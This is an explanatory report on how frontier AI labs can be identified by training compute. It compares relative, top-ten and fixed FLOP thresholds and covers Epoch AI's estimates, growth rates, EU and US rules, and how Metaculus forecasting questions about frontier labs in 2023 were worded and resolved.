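# Defining a frontier AI lab by training compute, and which developers qualified in 2023

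## Why training compute is used to say who is at the frontier

A frontier AI lab is an organization that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Almost everyone counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but people disagree about other developers. Forecasters need a clear rule to score a prediction about "the number of frontier labs", and companies need one to know whether a law on frontier developers applies to them. Many forecasters, researchers and lawmakers base their rule on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under one common rule, a developer qualifies if its largest training run used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run known at the time.

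People who ask which labs are at the frontier usually want to know whose models are most capable. Training compute is only indirect evidence of that, but it became a common measure because the direct definitions proved hard to apply.

### What happens in a training run

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to a large amount of data and adapting the parameters so that the model learns from it. For a language model, the data are mostly text, which software first splits into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model's basic task is to predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the computer adjusts the parameters to make the errors slightly smaller, then moves on to more text. This whole process is called a training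 run, and at a leading lab it can use tens of thousands of chips.

Training starts with pretraining, a long stage on broad data, followed by shorter stages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Including the later stages therefore makes little difference to the total for 2023 models.

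The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Chip makers use nearly the same letters for speed: FLOP/s means operations per second, and it stands to FLOP as miles per hour stands to miles. Heim and Koessler give a small example. Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centers, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs

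312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The number 10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies it by ten, or one order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from 2024, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A single A100 running at peak speed would need roughly 105,000 weeks, or two thousand years, to do that much computation. Seven thousand of the chips would need fifteen weeks, but no real run holds peak speed throughout, so in practice it would take more chips or more weeks. With GPT-4 as the largest known run, a factor-of-ten rule would barely include a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is one order of magnitude smaller.

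### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

In July 2023, a large group of researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed regulating "frontier AI" through safety standards, registration and possibly licenses. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The term "frontier AI" was already in use, and the paper quotes an earlier definition in a footnote.

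The definition uses the word "possible" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. It covers models that could have dangerous capabilities as well as models that do. The group also judged that no deployed model yet appeared to have such capabilities. Read strictly, the definition therefore identified no frontier labs in July 2023, and left only a guess that some might qualify with the next generation of models. The group conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulatory use.

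The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and opened membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines these as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, so nothing the founders had on sale qualified them for membership. They presumably had the next generation of models in mind.

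The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* guidance, updated in October 2023, fixed this by including models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the "most advanced" ones. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Those three clearly qualified, but the wording doesn't settle whether a fourth model would, because it doesn't specify which tests a model has to match the leaders on, how closely, or how many models count as "most advanced". The government said it was still working to identify where the frontier lay.

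Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, ran into the same difficulty at workshops with people from academia, civil society and industry. They came away thinking that a satisfactory definition was hard to reach and that compute thresholds could play a useful role in one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still defines frontier AI by its capabilities and expressly sets no threshold for parameters or training compute. That is a reasonable choice for a survey of risks, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular company was a frontier lab on a particular day.

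### Why compute became the stand-in

Anderljung and colleagues argued that a regulatory definition should let a developer know before training whether the rules will cover the planned model. This favors a test based on how the model is made rather than on what the finished model can do. They suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute as an example. California has since written that figure into law, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, and the European Union uses 10^25.

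Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a measure. They write about regulating models, but most of their reasons also apply to identifying frontier labs, although the relative importance of those reasons changes.

The main reason for using training compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers measure a model's errors in predicting text with a number called loss, which falls in a regular way as training compute rises. These regularities, called scaling laws, are steady enough that, as Kaplan says, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on tasks that people care about, but this link is less regular. Anderljung and colleagues call loss an unreliable predictor for individual tasks, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few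 tasks.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, to its training compute, developer and release period. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. The paper's much higher figure, 80–90%, is for the best model of each period. Scale accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the data for the year to September 2023, and for 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the study period.

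The 80–90% figure is good evidence that the record rose because training runs grew. It is weaker evidence that compute can rank rivals who release models in the same month, and a rule for naming frontier labs depends on such rankings. The 45% figure is probably more relevant, and it means a lab could do much better or worse than its compute suggests.

Compute also has practical advantages over test scores. A developer can calculate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. It is a single quantity that keeps its meaning, whereas benchmarks go out of date within a few years, so it makes labs easier to compare at several past dates. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do well on a particular test, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

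Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in rented chips and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Anderljung and colleagues, using 2023 estimates, had put the larger run at around $100 million or more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A threshold near the top of the compute range therefore includes only a small group of very well-funded organizations, which is roughly what people mean by frontier labs.

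The last advantage is that outsiders can in principle check the figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler call compute "easily measurable", which is true for the developer and for a regulator who can demand the number. Everyone else has to estimate it, including forecasters, who have neither the cloud company's records nor the developer's plans.

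Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and none of these links is tight. A list of leading labs doesn't depend on the link between capability and risk, so compute is a somewhat better basis for such a list than for a safety rule. But better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less compute. Fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while adding little to the total. Pretraining could also come to matter less to a model's final capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes this change as already under way.

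For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter, followed by capability tests. Identifying frontier labs by compute alone relies on the measure more than its best-known defenders recommend.

### Epoch AI and its database

Most public estimates of training compute trace back to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that dates its founding to 2021. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, recalls in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it began as an effort to organize data on AI models. The resulting database held 3,545 models in June 2026.

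To enter the database, a model must have a learned component, must actually have been trained, and must be reliably documented. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or historical importance, or if its training cost more than $1 million and at least 1% of what the most expensive model to date cost. The cost criterion is the important one here, because a run with a tenth of the largest known run's compute should cost far more than 1% of the record. The criteria therefore will not exclude a serious candidate for a factor-of-ten list. However, the database has no entry for a large model trained in secret, so careful rules refer to the largest *known* run.

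Epoch AI's staff find models by following the news, company releases and benchmarks, and its *AI Models* page also describes an automated weekly search. Epoch adds the most prominent releases within days, while lesser ones can take months. If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, staff estimate it from the model's design and data or from the chips and training time, and label how far off the estimate may be. The page also offers a subset of "frontier models", which were in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

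Many institutions rely on this work, so a mistake in one entry can spread widely. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* page lists Stanford's AI Index as a user of its data, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Sequoia Capital as clients, and Google DeepMind and the UK's science and technology department as partners. Some of its customers are companies whose models it tracks. Its *Support us* page records model evaluations for xAI and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and OpenAI commissioned its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. None of these jobs was a compute estimate, but Sevilla has acknowledged that Epoch at first disclosed OpenAI's funding only to FrontierMath contributors who asked.

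### How fast the largest runs grow

In its 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, depending on the models and period measured. Notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9, excluding two game-playing systems with unusually high compute. The top ten language models grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

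The study also tested the trend against known cases. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute grew fourfold each year from there, it would reach 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023. Epoch estimates that the record models of those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

Growth has continued at roughly that pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in all. Epoch has also named xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of close to four times a year since GPT-4. By June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, more than 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, a scale that was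 new in March 2023.

Any list of frontier labs by compute needs a date, because the compute used in the largest training run grows four to five times a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months. If a list includes every developer within a factor of ten of the record, one that matched the record and then trained nothing bigger would drop off in about that time, even though its models were no worse.

Listing the frontier labs of 2023 by training compute starts with choosing a threshold and wording it so that two people who apply it get the same answer. The next step is to estimate the compute of each candidate's largest training run, often from very little information. Some estimates will be too rough to show whether a lab met the threshold. The last step is to name the developers that qualified and check whether they also had the best models.

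## Choosing where to draw the line

A compute threshold can take three forms. Forecasters often require a fraction of the compute used in the largest known run, Epoch AI requires a place among the ten largest runs, and lawmakers have mostly picked a fixed number of operations (FLOP). The form matters mainly when the same rule has to work at several dates, because on any single date each form sets a number of FLOP that a developer's largest run either reached or didn't. A lab that stops training bigger models stays above a fixed threshold but drops below a fractional one within a year or two.

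### A fraction of the largest known run

Under a relative threshold, a developer qualifies if

C_lab ≥ C_max / 10^w.

C_lab is the compute of the developer's largest run, C_max is the compute of the largest known run on the date in question, and w is the width of the band in orders of magnitude. Setting w = 1 gives the factor-of-ten rule.

Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus used a threshold relative to the highest-compute model in 2023. Epoch AI also mentions a 2023 analysis by Lohn of models "within 10% of the compute" of the previous record holder, which presumably means at least a tenth of it. Heim and Koessler raise the option of tying a legal threshold to the highest-compute model or setting it one order of magnitude below.

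If C_max grows by a factor g each year, a run that equaled the record when it appeared stays in the band for t years, where g^t = 10^w, or

t = w / log10(g).

Epoch AI puts g between 4 and 5. At 4.5 the logarithm is 0.653, which gives the times in the middle column.

| Width w | Share of the record needed | Years in the band at 4.5× a year | At 4× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
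| 1 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

How long a training run qualifies a lab as frontier depends much more on how far below the record the line is set than on the record's exact growth rate. Most labs start below the record, which shortens that time. A run with a fraction f of the record's compute qualifies for (w + log10 f) / log10(g) years, where w is the distance from the record to the line in orders of magnitude and g is the factor by which the record grows each year. Under the factor-of-ten rule, a run half as large as the record qualifies for about 13 months, and one a fifth as large qualifies for less than six months.

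In practice the record moves in jumps. GPT-4 raised it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, which put the threshold for a two-order band at 2 × 10^23. A developer whose largest run was the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23, would still have qualified almost three years after GPT-3 came out. It would have dropped out only in December, when Gemini Ultra raised the threshold to 5 × 10^23. Few people in 2023 would have called such a developer a frontier lab, which is a good reason not to use w = 2.

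A band of half an order of magnitude is too narrow. With Gemini Ultra as the record, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the line stood at 1.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4 was only about a quarter above it. Epoch AI regards even the estimates it labels "confident" as accurate only to within a factor of three, which is about half an order of magnitude. The band is no wider than the error in a good estimate, so a modest mistake about either model could have put OpenAI outside it. A full order of magnitude leaves more room for error and still excludes a lab within about a year and a half after it stops scaling. This threshold is a compromise, and surely appeals partly because ten is a round number.

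Some definitions measure the distance from the frontier in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad suite of benchmarks. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum's definition, under which a frontier model must outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a one-year lag in compute is a factor of 4.5, or w ≈ 0.65, so the factor-of-ten rule is somewhat looser. This conversion is rough because a lab can be a year behind in compute without being a year behind in capability.

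The main weakness of a relative threshold is that every developer's status depends on a single run. Overestimating C_max by a factor of three triples the threshold for every other developer. An unusually large run also raises the threshold, and Epoch AI prefers its top-ten rule to Lohn's partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. The known outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two game-playing systems that Epoch AI left out of its growth figures, which used most of their compute to simulate games. If a factor-of-ten list had treated one of them as the record, it would have compared the training compute of language models with that of a Go-playing system.

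### A place among the ten largest runs

Epoch AI's top-ten rule for its "frontier" label replaced an earlier test, which admitted models whose training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window. The researchers had picked 0.76 to match their intuition of what counted as frontier. They switched because the top-ten rule is simpler, less affected by outliers and small models, and closer to that intuition.

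On the same data, covering 2010 to May 2024, the switch raised the estimated growth rate from 3.7 to 5.3 times a year. The number of places affects the growth rate much less. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, the rate falls between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, and a separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives the growth gives similar results for the top 5, 10 and 15. Epoch AI set the cutoff at five rather than ten in an older version of its database page, and its trends dashboard still tracks the top five language models.

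A growth trend can have the same slope whether it is measured on the top five models or the top twenty, but a company in seventh place would make only the longer list. Epoch AI chose ten for statistical reasons. When it compared the growth of Chinese and other models, it took a separate top ten for each group because using only the largest model would have left too little data. Training compute for the Chinese top ten had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, against 4.8 times elsewhere. At those rates, a developer that started level with the record and grew at the Chinese pace would take about four and a half years to fall behind by a factor of ten. A separate top ten would keep Chinese models on the list no matter how far behind they fell.

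A top-ten rule also ranks models, so one company can hold several of the ten places. It always has ten places, whereas a line set at a fraction of the record would admit fewer labs when one is far ahead and more when twenty are just below the record. The label describes a model's rank on its release date, so anyone listing the frontier labs at a particular time, such as November 2023, has to decide how long the label lasts. Epoch AI doesn't need to decide this because it uses the label to study trends.

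A top-ten list limits the effect of one bad estimate. If Epoch AI has overestimated the compute used in the largest run, the other nine models stay on the list. The top ten would be a useful cross-check on a factor-of-ten list, but a poor replacement for one.

### A fixed number of operations

The best-known fixed thresholds date from 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes these numbers as placeholders until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump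 revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's *AI Act* sets a threshold a tenth as high. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. But the developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its training data and its users.

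Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The two thresholds reflect different aims. As of mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations "at the frontier", those from 10^26 to 10^27 beyond it, and those from 10^24 to 10^25 below it. The EU chose to cover models at the frontier, while the US order was meant for models that didn't exist yet. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Both descriptions are now out of date, as the table comparing the thresholds with successive records shows. Its last row uses Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in mid-2026.

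| Largest known run | Factor-of-ten line | EU threshold (10^25) relative to the record | US order's threshold (10^26) relative to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | one half | five times |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023: 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | one fifth | twice |
| Grok 4, July 2025: 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | one fiftieth | one fifth |

In March 2023 the EU's threshold would have been stricter than the factor-of-ten rule, because a run would have needed at least half as much compute as GPT-4 to qualify. By July 2025 a run needed only 2% as much compute as the largest run to date. The threshold was the same, but w in the formula had risen from 0.3 to 1.7.

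A fixed threshold still has advantages. A developer can compare it with a planned run without knowing anything about its competitors, and nobody has to agree on which run is the largest. It also suits questions about scale, such as how many companies have ever trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. But it works as a definition of the frontier only for a year or two around the date it was chosen.

### How many models each line would cover

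A forecast published in April 2025 estimated, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, which the US government's AI Diffusion Framework used to define "controlled models", the range was 45 to 148. The forecast also predicted that the number of models newly exceeding a fixed threshold would grow each year. With a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest training run, the yearly number would stay nearly constant, at a median of 14 to 16 models from 2025 to 2028.

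Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, describes the mechanism in more detail. Its researchers first project the largest training run of each future year by multiplying the developer's spending on the computing cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. They then take the historical distribution of training compute, in which a few models are near the record and many are far below it, and adjust it for how many models they expect near the record. Finally, they draw the year's models at random from the adjusted distribution and count how many exceed a threshold.

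More models exceed a fixed threshold as the record for training compute rises. A model needs at least a tenth of the record's compute to exceed the threshold when the record is ten times the threshold, but only a hundredth when it is a hundred times, and many more models have that much. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to go from the frontier in 2025 to average in 2030. The total number of models also grows, by 18% a year in the median scenario.

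In that scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when it would require a $200 billion cluster. Epoch AI first assumed about $300 billion but lowered the figure after finding that it implied too much demand for electricity. The other two scenarios are meant as plausible extremes. In the conservative one, spending stalls at $30 billion per cluster and only three models a year come near the record. In the aggressive one, a single cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models a year come near the record.

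| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The two forecasts agree on the general pattern but differ on the details. Epoch AI's median passes 80 models above 10^26 by 2028 and 200 by 2030, so its figure for the end of 2028 lies between those numbers, in the upper part of the earlier forecast's range of 45 to 148 or above it. Epoch AI's forecast is the lower of the two for models near the frontier. Its median has 11 models with more than a tenth of the record's compute in 2030, after growth of 11% a year. That rate implies six or seven such models in 2025 and about nine in 2028, well below the earlier forecast's 14 to 16.

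Part of the gap comes from what each forecast counts. Epoch AI includes only notable models with a known or estimated compute figure, and it counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. The notability test should make little difference for models near the compute record. Missing data may matter more, because only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a compute figure. Epoch AI also bases its 11% figure on the whole period since 2010, although the number of models near the frontier rose much faster between 2019 and 2024.

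None of this explains why Epoch AI's count above 10^26 FLOP is so high, since a narrower definition should lower it. A more likely reason is the assumed growth of the largest training run. If that run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will reach 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which is 100 times the 10^26 threshold.

The number of models above the relative threshold is less certain to stay stable than a median of 14 to 16 suggests. Epoch AI calls the historical trend in near-frontier models weak and forecasts between 3 and 56 of them in 2030, depending on the scenario. A relative threshold rises with the largest training run, so larger runs alone don't lengthen the list, but it can still grow if more companies can afford to keep up. That seems right for a definition of frontier labs, because there would then be more labs at the frontier. There should also be fewer labs than models, though neither forecast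 estimates the number of labs.

### Whether a legal threshold can move

Lawmakers who want to avoid covering hundreds of models have to adjust the threshold over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s as a precedent. The rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

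*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds an argument from banking, where regulators saw firms arrange their business around fixed thresholds, and predicts that AI developers will find a moving threshold harder to plan around. But it also argues that rules should tighten when capabilities surge, and a relative compute threshold does the opposite. If one lab suddenly trains a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold rises tenfold, and rivals can drop out of the law's scope even though their models are no less dangerous. This is the most serious objection to using a relative threshold for safety regulation. Heim and Koessler similarly say that raising a threshold to spare companies and regulators work means accepting more risk for society. The objection does not apply to a list of leading labs, because falling behind is a good reason to remove a lab from the list.

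A compute threshold can also be updated in different ways. The simplest is to let a regulator revise it, as the US order and the EU's law both do. Two versions of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used other methods. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, so better algorithms would have brought smaller runs into scope. The final version covered only runs that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have automatically excluded larger and larger runs. An agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

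American administrative law makes it slow for an agency to revise a rule. The agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the record for training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would become about 20 times larger during a two-year rulemaking. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China.

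A revised threshold also has to withstand legal challenges. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still tell an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition current, but it now has to do so explicitly. If the statute lets the agency adjust only a compute figure, the agency may be unable to adapt when compute stops being a good measure. But if the statute gives the agency broad discretion, opponents can invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. They may also invoke the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. That doctrine is a weak constraint now, but the Court could strengthen it.

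*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends letting regulators replace the metric as well as update the threshold, and it advises against using training compute alone.

The EU faces fewer legal obstacles to changing its threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this procedure a good model because it doesn't require full approval by the European Parliament. Heim and Koessler think the Act practically calls for such updates. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, which they read as a group that changes over time, so the compute threshold should change with it. The Act also lists better algorithms as a reason for amendment,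 and those could justify a lower threshold.

So far the easier procedure hasn't produced a quick revision, and the delay looks more political than legal. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a threshold review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Digital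 Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act, but its summary of changes doesn't mention the compute threshold.

Writing the formula itself into a statute would avoid repeated revisions, but it would remove the advance certainty that makes compute attractive to regulators. A company planning a run can't be sure of its status under C_max / 10^w, because C_max depends on what its rivals train in the meantime. Rivals may also keep their figures secret, in which case a regulator would have to establish C_max and defend it against companies that disagreed. Forecasters have an easier job because they can settle a question about 2023 after the year is over, using whatever estimates have come out since, and an error in C_max carries no legal penalty.

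## Wording the rule so that it gives one answer

Two people could apply the rule "at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run" to April 2023 and name different labs, depending on which compute figures they accept. One might accept only figures that developers had published. OpenAI had published none for GPT-4, so the largest known run would probably be PaLM, a 2022 language model for which Google reported about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^23. The other might accept Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^24, eight times higher. A developer whose largest run was the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would count as a frontier lab only on the first reading.

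The disagreement comes entirely from the word "known". Other parts of the rule are just as ambiguous, and forecasters who used such a rule in 2023 ran into several of these problems.

### The Metaculus questions of May 2023

Metaculus scores forecasters once it declares a question's outcome, which it calls resolving the question. In May 2023 its users opened a set of questions about "Frontier AI labs". dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked for a number in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked about location in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, as did PeterWildeford (2023) in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, and both questions later resolved Yes. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023) was about whether at least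 three such labs would promise to constrain their AI's capabilities. By November 2025 forecasters gave that a 0.5% chance, and it resolved No, according to Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*.

Metaculus' summaries of these questions show only titles, dates, forecasts and outcomes, not the exact definition of a frontier lab. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the joint-statement question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing*, but it refers readers to Metaculus' resolution criteria for the definition. The copy lists the labs that met the definition on April 28, 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them with roughly tenfold growth in training compute. The copy also specifies that a signatory had to be a frontier lab when it signed.

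The remark about tenfold growth fits a threshold set relative to the largest training run. If the threshold was a tenth of that run's compute, the four developers just outside it had used about a hundredth. A rule that included developers within two orders of magnitude of the largest run would then have put those four right at its cutoff, and the number of frontier labs could have been four or eight depending on the wording.

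The forecasts for the end of 2025 suggest that people remained unsure how to count labs. In February 2025, the median forecast among 27 Metaculus forecasters was 5.2 labs, with a range of 3.8 to 7.0 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. By November, the median among 67 forecasters was 6 and the range was 4.6 to 8.1. The range hadn't narrowed, even though only weeks remained and almost every model that could matter was already public. Some of the spread may come from old forecasts that nobody updated, but much of it was probably due to uncertainty about how Metaculus would count the labs.

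Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) resolved Yes in February 2024, more than three months before the question about a Chinese frontier lab. It's hard to see how China could have had a frontier model without a frontier lab, so either the two questions used different definitions or Metaculus took longer to settle one of them.

Question writers can avoid this problem by naming the labs. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, another copy of a Metaculus question, was about whether at least one of those three would announce a pause for safety reasons before 2026. That can be settled without a compute estimate. But a list of names leaves out newcomers. By July 2025 xAI had the largest known training run, and a pause by xAI wouldn't have counted.

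### Which run sets the line, and on what date

A rule based only on published compute figures would leave out most of the labs it is meant to cover. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed, meaning that outsiders can't download the model. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27, including all the closed 2026 releases in the sample.

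Even a rule that accepts estimates can rely on an outdated record if nobody has estimated the compute of a newer, larger run. The threshold is then too low, and more developers can qualify. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then, and the threshold, at a tenth of the record, would have been above 2 × 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^25.

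Accepting rumors lets false reports affect the answer. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* resolves Yes if credible media report such a run before 2027. A false report would make that one answer wrong, but under a relative threshold it could change the cutoff for every developer. It seems better to ignore a rumor until a named organization has used it to make an estimate.

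A model has at least three dates the rule could use: the start of training, the end of training and the release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If the rule uses the end of training, the compute record rose seven months before the public had heard of the model, and a list of frontier labs for December 2022 would have to be revised after the release. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its study of the length of training runs, where it ranks models by their compute at the time of publication.

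The gap between the dates may matter more as runs get longer. According to the same study, developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. A record that grows 4.5-fold a year roughly triples in nine months, so a developer could start a run that matches the current record and release the model when the record is about three times as high.

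*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) offers a partial remedy for companies that have to plan around a relative threshold. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would note the largest existing model by training compute. Any model trained during that period would face extra requirements if it used at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold would stay fixed for the three months, during which the record for training compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A company whose training run lasts longer than three months still can't be certain what the threshold will be.

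Without the words "or exceeded it", the rule could exclude the largest training run, because a model trained with 20 times the record compute isn't literally within one order of magnitude of the record. "At least a tenth of" avoids the problem more simply.

### How long a run counts

A plain factor-of-ten rule needs no expiry date for old runs as long as the record for training compute keeps growing. But if the record stalled for five years, a company that had trained one large model and then closed its research division would stay on the list throughout.

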